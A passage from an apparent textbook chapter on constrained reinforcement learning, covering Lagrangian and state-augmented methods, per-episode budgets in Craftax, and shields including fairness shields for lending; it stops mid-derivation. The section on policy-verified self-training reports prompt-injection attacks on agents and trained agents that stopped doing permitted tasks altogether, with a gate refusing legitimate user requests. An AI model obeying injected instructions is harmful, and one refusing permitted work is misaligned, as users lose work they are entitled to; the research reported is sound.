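*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) showed that this problem is general. Its example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The robot can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available at each step. No fixed set of weights on the three places singles out that policy. Most weights send the robot to one region permanently or keep it out of both for half the time.

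This happens because a constrained MDP often needs a random policy to be optimal, but fixing λ turns it into an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy without randomness. Solving the problem with the right λ gives the highest reward possible within the budget, which is 0.5 in the two-action case, but may not give a policy that achieves it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every value of λ. After deployment, the multiplier update keeps running, and the agent acts on the current value. The multiplier is then a running record of how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements. They proved that, with probability one, the long-run average along the agent's path meets every constraint. They also proved that the agent's expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds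 how far a single step can be from its target. In the two-action case B is 0.5, so the loss is at most 0.075.

The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, that the measured averages are unbiased and that training has found the best policy for each λ. Training a neural network may not find that policy. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The theorem doesn't limit violations over a short period, such as the first ten rounds above.

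This solution makes a lending system harder to examine. Whether a borderline applicant gets a loan could depend on the multiplier that day, which in turn depends on how the lender treated earlier applicants. An auditor who tests the network without knowing the multiplier can't tell what the system will do. A randomised policy has a similar drawback because it can give two identical applicants different answers, which conflicts with the individual fairness rules in the previous section.

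### Keeping to the budget during training

The multiplier reacts to violations only after they have happened. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compared it to a controller that responds only to accumulated error and tends to overshoot. They added terms for the current error and its rate of change, as in an ordinary industrial controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises this design with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulations.

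The problem gets worse when the limit applies in every state instead of on average, because each state then needs its own multiplier. For example, a lender might want the rule to hold at every credit score. When there are many states, engineers use a neural network to supply the multipliers. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training that network with the usual update causes severe oscillations. The paper steadies the training by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

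Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the budget at each learning step. The algorithm considers only policies close to the current one and estimates how each would change the reward and the cost. It then picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. The estimates come from samples, so the true cost can still exceed the budget.

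*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark that compares such algorithms on simulated robots, found that CPO and similar methods earned almost as much reward as unconstrained learners but were less safe than Lagrangian methods, particularly in complex tasks. The Lagrangian methods had trouble earning reward with robot arms.

A constraint on the wrong quantity does not help. Valdrighi and colleagues tested FOCOPS, another constrained learning algorithm, in a simulation of bail decisions that used data from the COMPAS dispute. FOCOPS ended with an accuracy gap of 0.13 between the two groups, compared with 0.09 for a learner with no fairness rule. It measured fairness only among people it had released, which is another case of selective labels.

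### What an expected budget permits

A constrained MDP limits the expected cost, which is an average over episodes. If the limit is one violation per episode, a policy can meet it by committing one violation in every episode, or by committing none in 99% of episodes and 100 in each of the rest. If an episode is one year at one branch of a bank, the second policy could mean that 99 branches had no violations and one branch had 100.

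This problem is worse when costs can be negative, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Under the demographic parity cost above, a lender that favours group A by 0.5 in half of its runs and group B by 0.5 in the other half has an expected gap of zero.

Developers of language models have met the same difficulty. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a model to be helpful while keeping the expected harmfulness of its answers under a threshold. It uses a Lagrangian whose multiplier adjusts during training, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a problem it calls "safety compensation", in which safe answers offset harmful ones in the average. If a positive score means harmful and the threshold is zero, an answer that scores −3 offsets one that scores +3, although the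 second is still harmful. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), there is no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. That paper adds a statistical guarantee.

One way to stop runs with few violations from offsetting runs with many is to let the agent see how much of its budget is left. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state. Leaving out discounting, the remaining budget starts at the full budget d and falls by the cost of each step, so an agent that has committed two of its three allowed violations has one left and can act more cautiously. If the remaining budget falls below zero, every later step carries an infinite penalty. A policy with a finite expected penalty must therefore stay within the budget with probability one.

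Computers can't train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one. They proved that as the penalty grows, the value of the best policy approaches that of the best policy under an infinite penalty. A network trained this way is still an approximation and can go over budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses a similar design for other limits, including one on the probability of exceeding the budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one. This allows a proven limit on the total violation during learning, but the method is no longer designed to meet the budget with probability one.

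### Average and per-episode compliance in Craftax

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much the choice between an average budget and a per-episode one matters. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, fights and builds tools, and gave it three dilemmas in which breaking a rule can earn points:

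- In No Killing, the agent must not kill harmless creatures, which are an easy source of food. It can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, each unit of wood beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, the agent must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

The study compared four training methods. The first subtracts 10 points for each violation, and some versions also end the episode after one violation or after four. The second uses a weighted sum of game score and violations, with five different weights. The third is the Lagrangian method, with budgets that range from an average of 0.5 to 4 violations per episode. The fourth scores each episode as a whole with a formula that makes the game score count for almost nothing once the agent exceeds its budget.

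If R is the game score, v the number of violations and k the number allowed, the formula for the fourth method is

u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) × R − ρv

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and ρ is a small penalty for each violation, equal to 1 in the versions that allow some violations. With k = 1 and a game score of 34, an episode is worth about 32.9 with one violation and about −1.9 with two.

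The method applies this formula to each episode before averaging, so a clean episode can't offset the violations in another. Take two episodes with a score of 34 each, one with no violations and one with two. If the method averaged first, each episode would count as having one violation, and the result would be 32.9. Applying the formula first gives 34 and −1.9, which average about 16.

To train on this, Singh and colleagues reward the agent at each step by how much that step changes u, so the rewards add up to the value of the whole episode. They also include the running totals of score and violations in the agent's input, because the best action depends on how much of the budget is left.

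Altogether they trained agents in 183 runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per setting. They then scored every agent in the same version of the game, with no penalties and no early endings, and counted each violation separately. On average return and average violations, the four methods were indistinguishable. The theory predicts this, because both averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a weighted sum can reach the same trade-offs. The differences appeared in individual episodes. These are the results for No Killing, from about 2,400 episodes per agent:

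| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode formula, one violation allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent never committed three violations in one episode. It was still over budget in 0.4% of episodes, because both its policy and the game are partly random.

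The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is closer than it might seem. Singh and colleagues chose that agent, which had a budget of half a violation on average, because its return matched. Its training never required it to keep each episode to one violation, but it nearly did. The difference between 1.04 and 1.14 is also small for an experiment with three runs per setting. The weighted-sum agent did much worse, but it also committed almost twice as many violations per step as the Lagrangian agent, so part of its longer tail comes from breaking the rule more often.

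The gap was wider on Sustainability. At a similar return, the per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%. The paper also reports means of 1.14 and 3.73 violations, respectively, for the worst tenth of episodes. If a tenth of all episodes had at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least two, so 1.14 makes sense only as an average over training runs that behaved very differently. One run on this dilemma collapsed. The budget was also a weak test there, because an extra violation gained the agent only about as much reward as the formula deducted for it.

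The Proportional Force dilemma was almost useless as a test of compliance, since an agent trained without the rule hardly ever broke it. But it did show a danger in learning the rule from examples. Singh and colleagues had also trained a small network to imitate their scoring rule. The network's examples for this dilemma included no episode with more than one violation, and at high game scores the network rated three violations as better than one.

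To test whether the per-episode agent did better only because it could see its running totals, the study gave the same totals to a control agent trained on a weighted sum. The control agent's worst-tenth mean was 1.12 at a return of 32.5, close to the 1.18 that an ordinary weighted-sum agent had at 32.9. The extra information made little difference, which suggests that the scoring formula was the cause. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the control agent's return was lower than the 34.2 in the main comparison.

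Following the rule lowered the score under every method. On No Killing, the agent with no rule scored 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Agents that kept violations close to zero scored between 5.2 and 6.2 points lower, or about 16%. Agents that were allowed one violation lost about 2.9 points with the per-episode formula and 2.7 with the Lagrangian method, a difference well within the margin of error. In this game, then, limiting violations in every episode lowered the score no more than limiting the average did. The study does not cover other environments or compare its method with *Sauté RL*, the closest alternative.

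A game has clear episodes, but a lender would have to define them, for example as calendar years. The budget resets each episode, so a per-episode limit has the same weakness as the monthly filter described earlier.

### Projecting each update onto a permitted set

Another approach, called projection, corrects the policy itself after every learning step. In the two-action example, the engineer could require the probability of A to be at most 0.5. If an update raised it to 0.6, the software would move it back to the nearest permitted value, 0.5. Projection here finds the half-and-half policy that no fixed multiplier could single out.

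de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*, apply projection to systems that choose which of several AI agents should handle a task. The authors work at the bank Santander, and their simulated tasks include fraud detection and payments monitoring. When such a system learns from feedback, it can end up choosing the same agent every time. To prevent this, they project each update onto a set of permitted parameters that the learner can't change.

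In the fraud scenario, the probability of choosing the favourite agent reached 1.00 without projection and 0.94 with it. In payments monitoring, the figures were 0.985 and 0.95. In financial reporting, both were 0.44, because the learner never reached the edge of the permitted set. So projection prevented complete dominance, but one agent still handled nearly all the work in two of the three scenarios. The average reward was almost the same with and without projection. The paper doesn't state the maximum concentration it allowed, so readers can't check whether the results stayed within it. The experiments also assume a perfect judge of every output and use synthetic rewards.

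If the projection is correct, the parameters are in the permitted set after every update. This is a stronger guarantee than a penalty gives, but the rule has to be written as a constraint on the parameters. A limit on the probability of one action is easy to write that way, whereas for a large neural network nobody can readily specify which weights keep an approval gap under 0.05, particularly when the gap also depends on who applies.

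### Training on a rule checker's verdicts

Many AI agents run behind a gate, a program that checks each action against a written policy and blocks forbidden ones. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, uses the gate's verdicts as training data. The agents handle tasks such as banking and travel booking, while attackers hide instructions in the text the agents read. The agent attempts each task several times with the gate off. The gate then checks the records, and the software pairs a successful, compliant attempt with one that broke a rule. The rule-breaking attempt is cut off just after the forbidden action. Training on these pairs makes the compliant behaviour more likely and the forbidden behaviour less likely.

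On new tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. In a control experiment where the rejected examples were failures that broke no rule, 31.9% of runs still had a violation. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the gate's information about the rules. Some of the improvement carried over to office tasks with their own rules, none of which the agent had trained on, and violations there fell from 34.8% to 16.7%.

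Part of the gain came from avoiding regulated actions altogether. Permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. In the travel tasks, the agent stopped creating calendar events, and its success on tasks that needed them dropped from 64% to zero. On a separate airline benchmark, one version stopped changing bookings at all. Yu found that agents learn the boundary of a rule better when they see the same action in both permitted and forbidden situations, though this was not always enough.

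The gate also made mistakes. In 26 of the 71 successful training runs that it marked as violations, it had refused exactly what the user asked for. An agent trained on such verdicts learns the rule as the gate applies it, including the errors, and the reported violation rates come from the same gate. Yu recommends checking the gate against legitimate requests before training and keeping it on afterwards. The gate stepped in during 39.2% of runs before training and 8.8% after.

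## Blocking forbidden actions: shields

Training can make violations rare, but a trained policy may still choose a forbidden action, so Yu recommends keeping the gate on afterwards. A gate that only compares each action with the written rule can miss actions that are harmless when taken but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields designed to prevent this. Before the system runs, software works out the situations in which the agent can still be sure of keeping the rule. The shield then blocks every action that might take the agent out of those situations.

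### Building a classical shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres enter each second while the inflow valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre leaves each second whether it is open or closed. The agent controls the valve and learns to save energy. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and after opening or closing the valve, it must wait at least three seconds before changing it again.

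Building a shield requires a specification and a model of the environment. The specification must be a safety property. Software can translate it from temporal logic into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace and enters an error state when the agent breaks the rule. The model is also an automaton and must include everything the environment might do, such as every inflow between 1 and 2 litres, but it doesn't need probabilities or exact flow rates.

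The software combines the two into a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. For the tank, this game has 602 states. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve such a game by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that violates the rule.
2. Mark every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state on the next step, whatever the agent does.
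3. Repeat step 2 until there are no more states to mark.

The unmarked states form the winning region. In each of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region, however the environment responds. The shield allows those actions and blocks all others.

In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres might flow in and none out, and any level above 99 litres is too full in the model. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away in the three seconds after the valve closes.

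Enforcing compliance rules can require the same foresight. Suppose a regulator caps a lender's outstanding credit at £10 million, and each approved customer gets a £10,000 credit line that the lender can't withdraw. The lender has opened 1,000 lines, and customers have drawn £4 million. A gate that compares the current balance with the cap would allow one more approval. A shield would block it, because all 1,001 customers could then draw the full amount, £10.01 million, and the lender could not stop them.

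### Menus and corrections

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. With 95 litres in the tank and the valve closed, a pre-shield offers only "keep it closed", and a post-shield changes "open" to "keep it closed".

Both designs give the same guarantee. A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and engineers can add it to a policy already trained without it, but they have to decide what replaces a blocked action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several options: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. The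 agent can also submit a ranking of actions, as Alshiekh and colleagues propose, and the shield takes the first safe one.

In lending, this choice affects applicants. When a £10,000 credit line would risk exceeding the cap, the lender could refuse the applicant or offer a smaller line that stays within it. Either option may satisfy the specification, so the safety proof gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

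### Why the guarantee covers any policy

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the winning region, where no state violates the rule. The shield lets through only actions that keep the system in the region for every response the model allows, so the next state is also in the region, and so is every state after that.

This argument holds however the policy chooses its actions, whether it is a neural network that nobody can interpret, a half-trained agent or a random number generator. This is the main advantage of shields over the training methods in the previous section, whose results depend on how well the training went. A larger network also doesn't make a shield harder to build, because the effort depends only on the rule and the model of the environment.

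Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, it could no longer rule out a violation after that action. An engineer who finds the shield too strict therefore has to supply a more precise model or relax the rule.

Researchers tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. In Seaquest the agent was a neural network that received only images of the screen. The shielded agent scored about as well as an unshielded one and never broke the rules. But the shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's simulator instead of using the images, and few real systems have such a reliable source.

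A shield built this way may also stop blocking actions if its model of the environment is wrong. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so when the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won for the agent. In the water-tank game, all such cases lead to a single state from which the agent can't lose, so the shield no longer has to block anything. Engineers would want an alarm and a fallback at that point. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as landing a drone, or allowing only the safest action available.

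### Limiting risk one step at a time

A classical shield treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one, which can leave the agent with very little freedom. In a small navigation task with slippery floors, Heck and colleagues found that a classical shield allowed only 2% of the choices a reward-seeking agent would otherwise have made. In other cases there is no winning region at all, because the bad outcome can't be ruled out, such as a drone colliding with another aircraft or a borrower defaulting on a loan.

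*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that tolerate some risk. For each action, the software calculates the probability of harm if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability is too high compared with that of the safest action. Other versions compare it with a fixed limit.

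Such a shield doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step, the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which causes harm with probability 0.1. The rule is that the total probability of harm must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take B at most once. At every step, the shield calculates that B followed only by A carries a risk of 0.1, and allows it. An agent that takes B all four times causes harm with probability

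1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

The calculation at each step assumes that the agent will be careful later, but the shield never makes it be careful.

A limit set as a multiple of the safest action's risk is zero when that action has no risk. The shield then blocks every risky action, as a classical shield does. This happened in all the tasks that Heck and colleagues tested.

A fixed limit also needs a time horizon. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a small probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually if the system runs forever, so they often limit the risk over a set number of steps, such as the length of a mission. A lender might use a year, but the calculation would then exclude a harm that appears after 14 months.

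### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

In the four-step example, a shield that remembers earlier actions could block B the second time, but memory is not enough when a run can branch. Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if it keeps every policy within the risk limit, and permissive if it never interferes with a policy already within it. A classical shield is both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield is both.

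Their example works as follows in terms of lending. Next year brings either a boom or a recession, each with probability 0.5. In either case the lender can be cautious, which is safe, or reckless, which is certain to breach a capital rule. The regulator tolerates a breach with probability at most 0.5. Three of the four possible policies are acceptable:

| In a boom | In a recession | Probability of a breach | Within the limit |
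|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | Cautious | 0.5 | Yes |
| Cautious | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

To be safe, a shield attached to the policy that is reckless in both cases has to intervene in at least one of them. If it intervenes in the recession, it will also intervene against the policy that is reckless only in a recession, because it receives the same information for both policies, namely that there is a recession and the policy is about to lend recklessly. That second policy is acceptable, so the shield is not permissive. If it intervenes in the boom instead, it wrongly blocks the policy that is reckless only in a boom.

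The risk limit applies to all possible runs together, but the shield observes only one of them. A shield that could inspect the policy could compute what the policy would have done in the other branch, but depending on that inspection would give up the main advantage of shielding, which is that it works for policies nobody understands.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose three compromises, which differ in what they assume about the branches that the shield doesn't observe.

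An optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in every other branch. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on its actual path, weighted by the probability of reaching each point. In the lending example, recklessness in a recession adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield allows it, and it allows recklessness in a boom for the same reason. The shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it also allows the policy of being reckless in both conditions, which is certain to cause a breach.

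A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about every other branch. In a recession, it assumes the lender would have been reckless in a boom, which already uses up the whole limit, so it blocks recklessness. In a boom, it makes the same assumption about a recession and blocks recklessness there too. This is always safe, but the lender can't use any of the risk the regulator tolerates.

A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows recklessness only in a recession, and another allows it only in a boom. A third allows it with probability up to 0.3 in a recession and up to 0.7 in a boom, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. There are usually many saturated shields, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them. If the two branches were two regions where the lender operates, choosing a shield would mean choosing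 which region's customers may face the risk.

Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that produces a complete one, so they approximate it from a log of the agent's choices. The software starts with a classical shield and goes through the log in order, adding each choice to the permitted set only if the worst permitted policy would still be within the limit. The order affects the result, because a useless risk early in the log can use up the allowance for a useful one later.

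The software can also extend the shield while the system is in use, but only between runs, because updating it during a run would remove the guarantee. For example, during a recession the shield would start to permit recklessness in recessions, and during a boom it would start to permit recklessness in booms. Either change would be acceptable alone, but together they make a breach certain.

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on a corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery tasks and a battery-powered device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. The step-by-step shield in the comparison was an additive version, which measures the difference from the safest action's risk instead of the ratio. These are the results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety, with a risk limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability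 of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

| Task | No shield | Classical | Step-by-step | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-powered device | 47.9% | 0%, allowed 77% | 47.9%, allowed about 100% | 9.7%, allowed 91% |
| Smaller drone task | 24.0% | 0%, allowed 21% | 24.0%, allowed about 100% | 20.0%, allowed 66% |
| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 0%, allowed 16% | 13.9%, allowed 92% | 20.0%, allowed 74% |

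In the first two tasks, the step-by-step shield had almost no effect. In the larger drone task, it happened to stay within the limit and allowed more than the shield built from a log, but nothing guaranteed that result. When the limit for the battery-powered device was 1%, the probability of harm was still 47.9% with the step-by-step shield, compared with 1.0% with the shield built from a log.

Shields built from logs worked less well for agents that acted at random. On the smaller drone task, such a shield allowed 72% of a random agent's choices, the same as a classical one. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats a sequence of actions, so its next action is hard to predict from the log. The pessimistic shield was almost as strict as the classical one on these tasks, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the step-by-step one.

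Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, and none used more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. Most of the shields came close to their best performance after about 40,000 additions from the log. All these results assume that the probabilities in the model are exactly right.

### Shields for models learned from data

A lender has to estimate default rates from its records, and treating those estimates as exact is dangerous when the sample is small. If 1 of 100 borrowers defaults, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If 100 of 10,000 default, the estimate is the same, but the interval is only about 0.8% to 1.2%.

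*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents shields that account for uncertainty in the model's transition probabilities. The method computes an interval for each probability and plans for the worst values within those intervals. All the intervals must be correct at once, so each needs a higher confidence level than the model as a whole. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, a simple correction requires 99.995% confidence in each interval.

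The guarantee involves two separate probabilities. Suppose the rule allows a 10% risk of violation and the confidence level is 95%. Then there is a 95% chance that the data produce a model containing the true probabilities. If they do, every policy that the shield permits has a violation risk of at most 10%. Otherwise, the guarantee does not limit the risk.

The shield keeps a violation budget, which starts at the tolerated probability. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The budget for a state must be at least the lowest risk achievable from there. The shield accepts the proposal if the average of the new budgets, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no higher than the current budget.

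This avoids the problem in the boom-and-recession example. The agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and can assign 1 to the recession and 0 to the boom, which average 0.5. It may then lend recklessly in a recession but must be cautious in a boom. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that their shield permits only safe policies and that, under certain conditions, the agent can still earn almost as much as with any safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent's division of the budget supplies the missing information about the other branch. However, the policy must produce these budgets, so an engineer can't simply attach the shield to a finished policy.

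The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The robust shields always stayed within the limit. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often broke it at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents frequently earned high rewards. In a slippery version of Pacman with few samples, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit, so the software could not build one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on 15 evaluation episodes and averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

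These sample sizes are easy to reach in a simulator but not in lending. The simulated lender in the first section has two actions and 20 states, one for each combination of ten credit scores and two groups. At 20,000 samples for each action in each state, it would need 800,000 observations. Half would be approvals, including 20,000 loans to people with the lowest credit score in each group. A lender could use less data if it accepted a stricter shield, but it would still have to make some loans it expects to lose money on.

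Data also can't prove that a transition is impossible, because one that never appears in the records may just be rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. A lender with records from ten years without a recession can't justify either assumption from its records alone. More data also doesn't help if the population has changed, because the intervals then narrow around probabilities that no longer apply.

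Similar caution applies to shields that keep learning. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates safe regions for systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. Its main theorem covers the calculation for a region chosen in advance, with independent data for each stage. If the software uses the same data to search for the region and then keeps updating the shield, the theorem applies only after a further check. The paper describes that version as a practical template motivated by the theory.

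### What the shield can observe

A correct model still doesn't help if the shield receives the wrong state. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. In TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer's software library, the user has to write a function for most environments that converts the agent's observations into states of the model. A bug in that function can give the shield the wrong state. A lending shield that relies on stated incomes has the same weakness when applicants exaggerate.

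Sometimes a relevant fact is hidden, such as whether an applicant would repay. Engineers can model this with a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only some information about the state. Finding the best policy for such a model is hard and can be undecidable. According to Könighofer and colleagues, engineers can still compute a cautious shield that allows only some of the safe actions, and such shields have worked on non-trivial examples.

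The number of states in the model also limits shields. Engineers can often leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature in a drone's environment, but deciding what to leave out takes expertise. Pranger and Könighofer say that reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields, partly because the models are difficult to build. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces.

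An alternative is to compute the shield while the system runs, and only for the situations it is about to meet. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did this for a two-player version of the game Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second. An earlier shield for a similar game took about six hours to compute in advance and covered only 10 steps. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this method can't detect dangers far ahead.

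### What a shielded agent has learned

Shields often make training faster, because the agent doesn't spend time on actions that end in failure. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to fly a delivery drone between buildings in wind. With shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps, the agent learned faster and collected more reward than without a shield. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent took a long detour and ended with a lower reward. Shields can also slow learning, because an agent sometimes needs to experience unsafe states to understand its task.

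Pranger and Könighofer found similar benefits in two grid worlds, averaging five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents fell in only a few times. In the other, the agent had to avoid an opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably, while the shielded agent soon reached the goal and kept clear of the opponent.

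In one Snake experiment, an agent trained with a shield won 96 of 100 games, and an agent trained without one won 54. Both had the shield during the test, so the result shows that an agent does better if it has trained with the shield it will use. It doesn't show that the agent trained with the shield had learned to avoid collisions. The comparison also favoured the shield, because the agents' only input was the distance to the next apple. They couldn't locate the other snake, so they had little chance of learning to avoid it.

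A shielded agent has probably not learned the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent after a post-shield replaces its unsafe action. One is to credit the unsafe action with the reward that the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to avoid the unsafe action and may learn to prefer it. The other is to penalise the unsafe action, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will never choose it. They conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training. With a pre-shield, the agent never takes a blocked action, so it never experiences what the action would have caused.

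*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that an agent can come to rely too much on its shield. If engineers suddenly switch the shield off, the agent still makes some good decisions but has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. The paper proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls gradually to zero, so that the agent sometimes takes an unsafe action and receives the penalty. This is reasonable in a simulator, but with real loan applicants it would mean committing the violations the shield was meant to prevent.

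The Snake researchers tried a gentler method, an "informed" shield, with a more capable agent. This shield penalizes the agent for every blocked action, so the agent learns which actions are dangerous without taking them. With a risk threshold of 50%, agents trained this way earned slightly more reward than agents with an ordinary shield.

A lender that uses a shield can't judge the policy from the decisions that reach applicants, because the shield has already corrected them. The lender also has to record what the policy originally chose. If the policy proposes more and more forbidden decisions, the lender is relying more heavily on the shield's model, even though recorded violations stay at zero.

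## Fairness shields: correcting a sequence of decisions

The shields in the previous section block actions that could lead to a forbidden state, but group fairness rarely rules out any single decision. A lender may refuse one applicant from group B, or ten in a row, as long as it treats group A similarly. A fairness shield therefore counts past decisions and changes some new ones to keep the two groups' approval rates close.

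Keeping two groups' approval rates close would be easy if the number of changed decisions didn't matter. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues give a rule that keeps any decision-maker's approval rate near a target. It approves the next applicant if the rate so far is at or below the target, and refuses otherwise. If a lender applied this rule to each group with the same target, the two rates would soon be almost equal. But the lender would then be deciding by people's place in the queue and ignoring its own model. The hard part is keeping the rates close while overruling the model as little as possible.

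### A hard bound at the lowest cost

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) develops shields for models that are already in use. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of changing it, and then makes the final decision. It receives no other information about the person, such as income or credit history.

The shield must keep the gap between the groups within the allowed amount after a set number of decisions, called the horizon, in every possible run. The gap is the difference between the groups' observed rates, and it counts as zero if nobody from one of the groups has applied. Earlier methods guaranteed fairness only on average over all runs, so a single run could still be very biased. Among all the shields that meet this requirement, the method picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

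The penalty for changing a decision can reflect the model's confidence, so that it is high for clear cases and low for borderline ones. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a company that serves customers in two languages, A and B, and screens 50 candidates for a team. The final hiring rates for speakers of the two languages may differ by at most 0.2. After 48 candidates, the company has hired 12 of 24 A speakers and 17 of 24 B speakers. The gap is 0.208, which is too large but still correctable.

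The 49th candidate speaks B, and the model recommends hiring them. If the shield follows that recommendation, it must then hire the last candidate if they speak A and reject them if they speak B, regardless of how good they are. If it rejects the 49th candidate, it can follow the model on the last one. The best choice depends on how much is lost by overriding the model. The shield might hire an outstanding 49th candidate, at the risk of having to override the model on the last one, but reject a borderline candidate.

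### Two applicants, worked by hand

The software finds the cheapest shield by working backwards from the horizon. Let V(h) be the lowest expected cost still to come after a history h. At the horizon, V is 0 if the gap is within the bound and infinite if it is not. Before the horizon,

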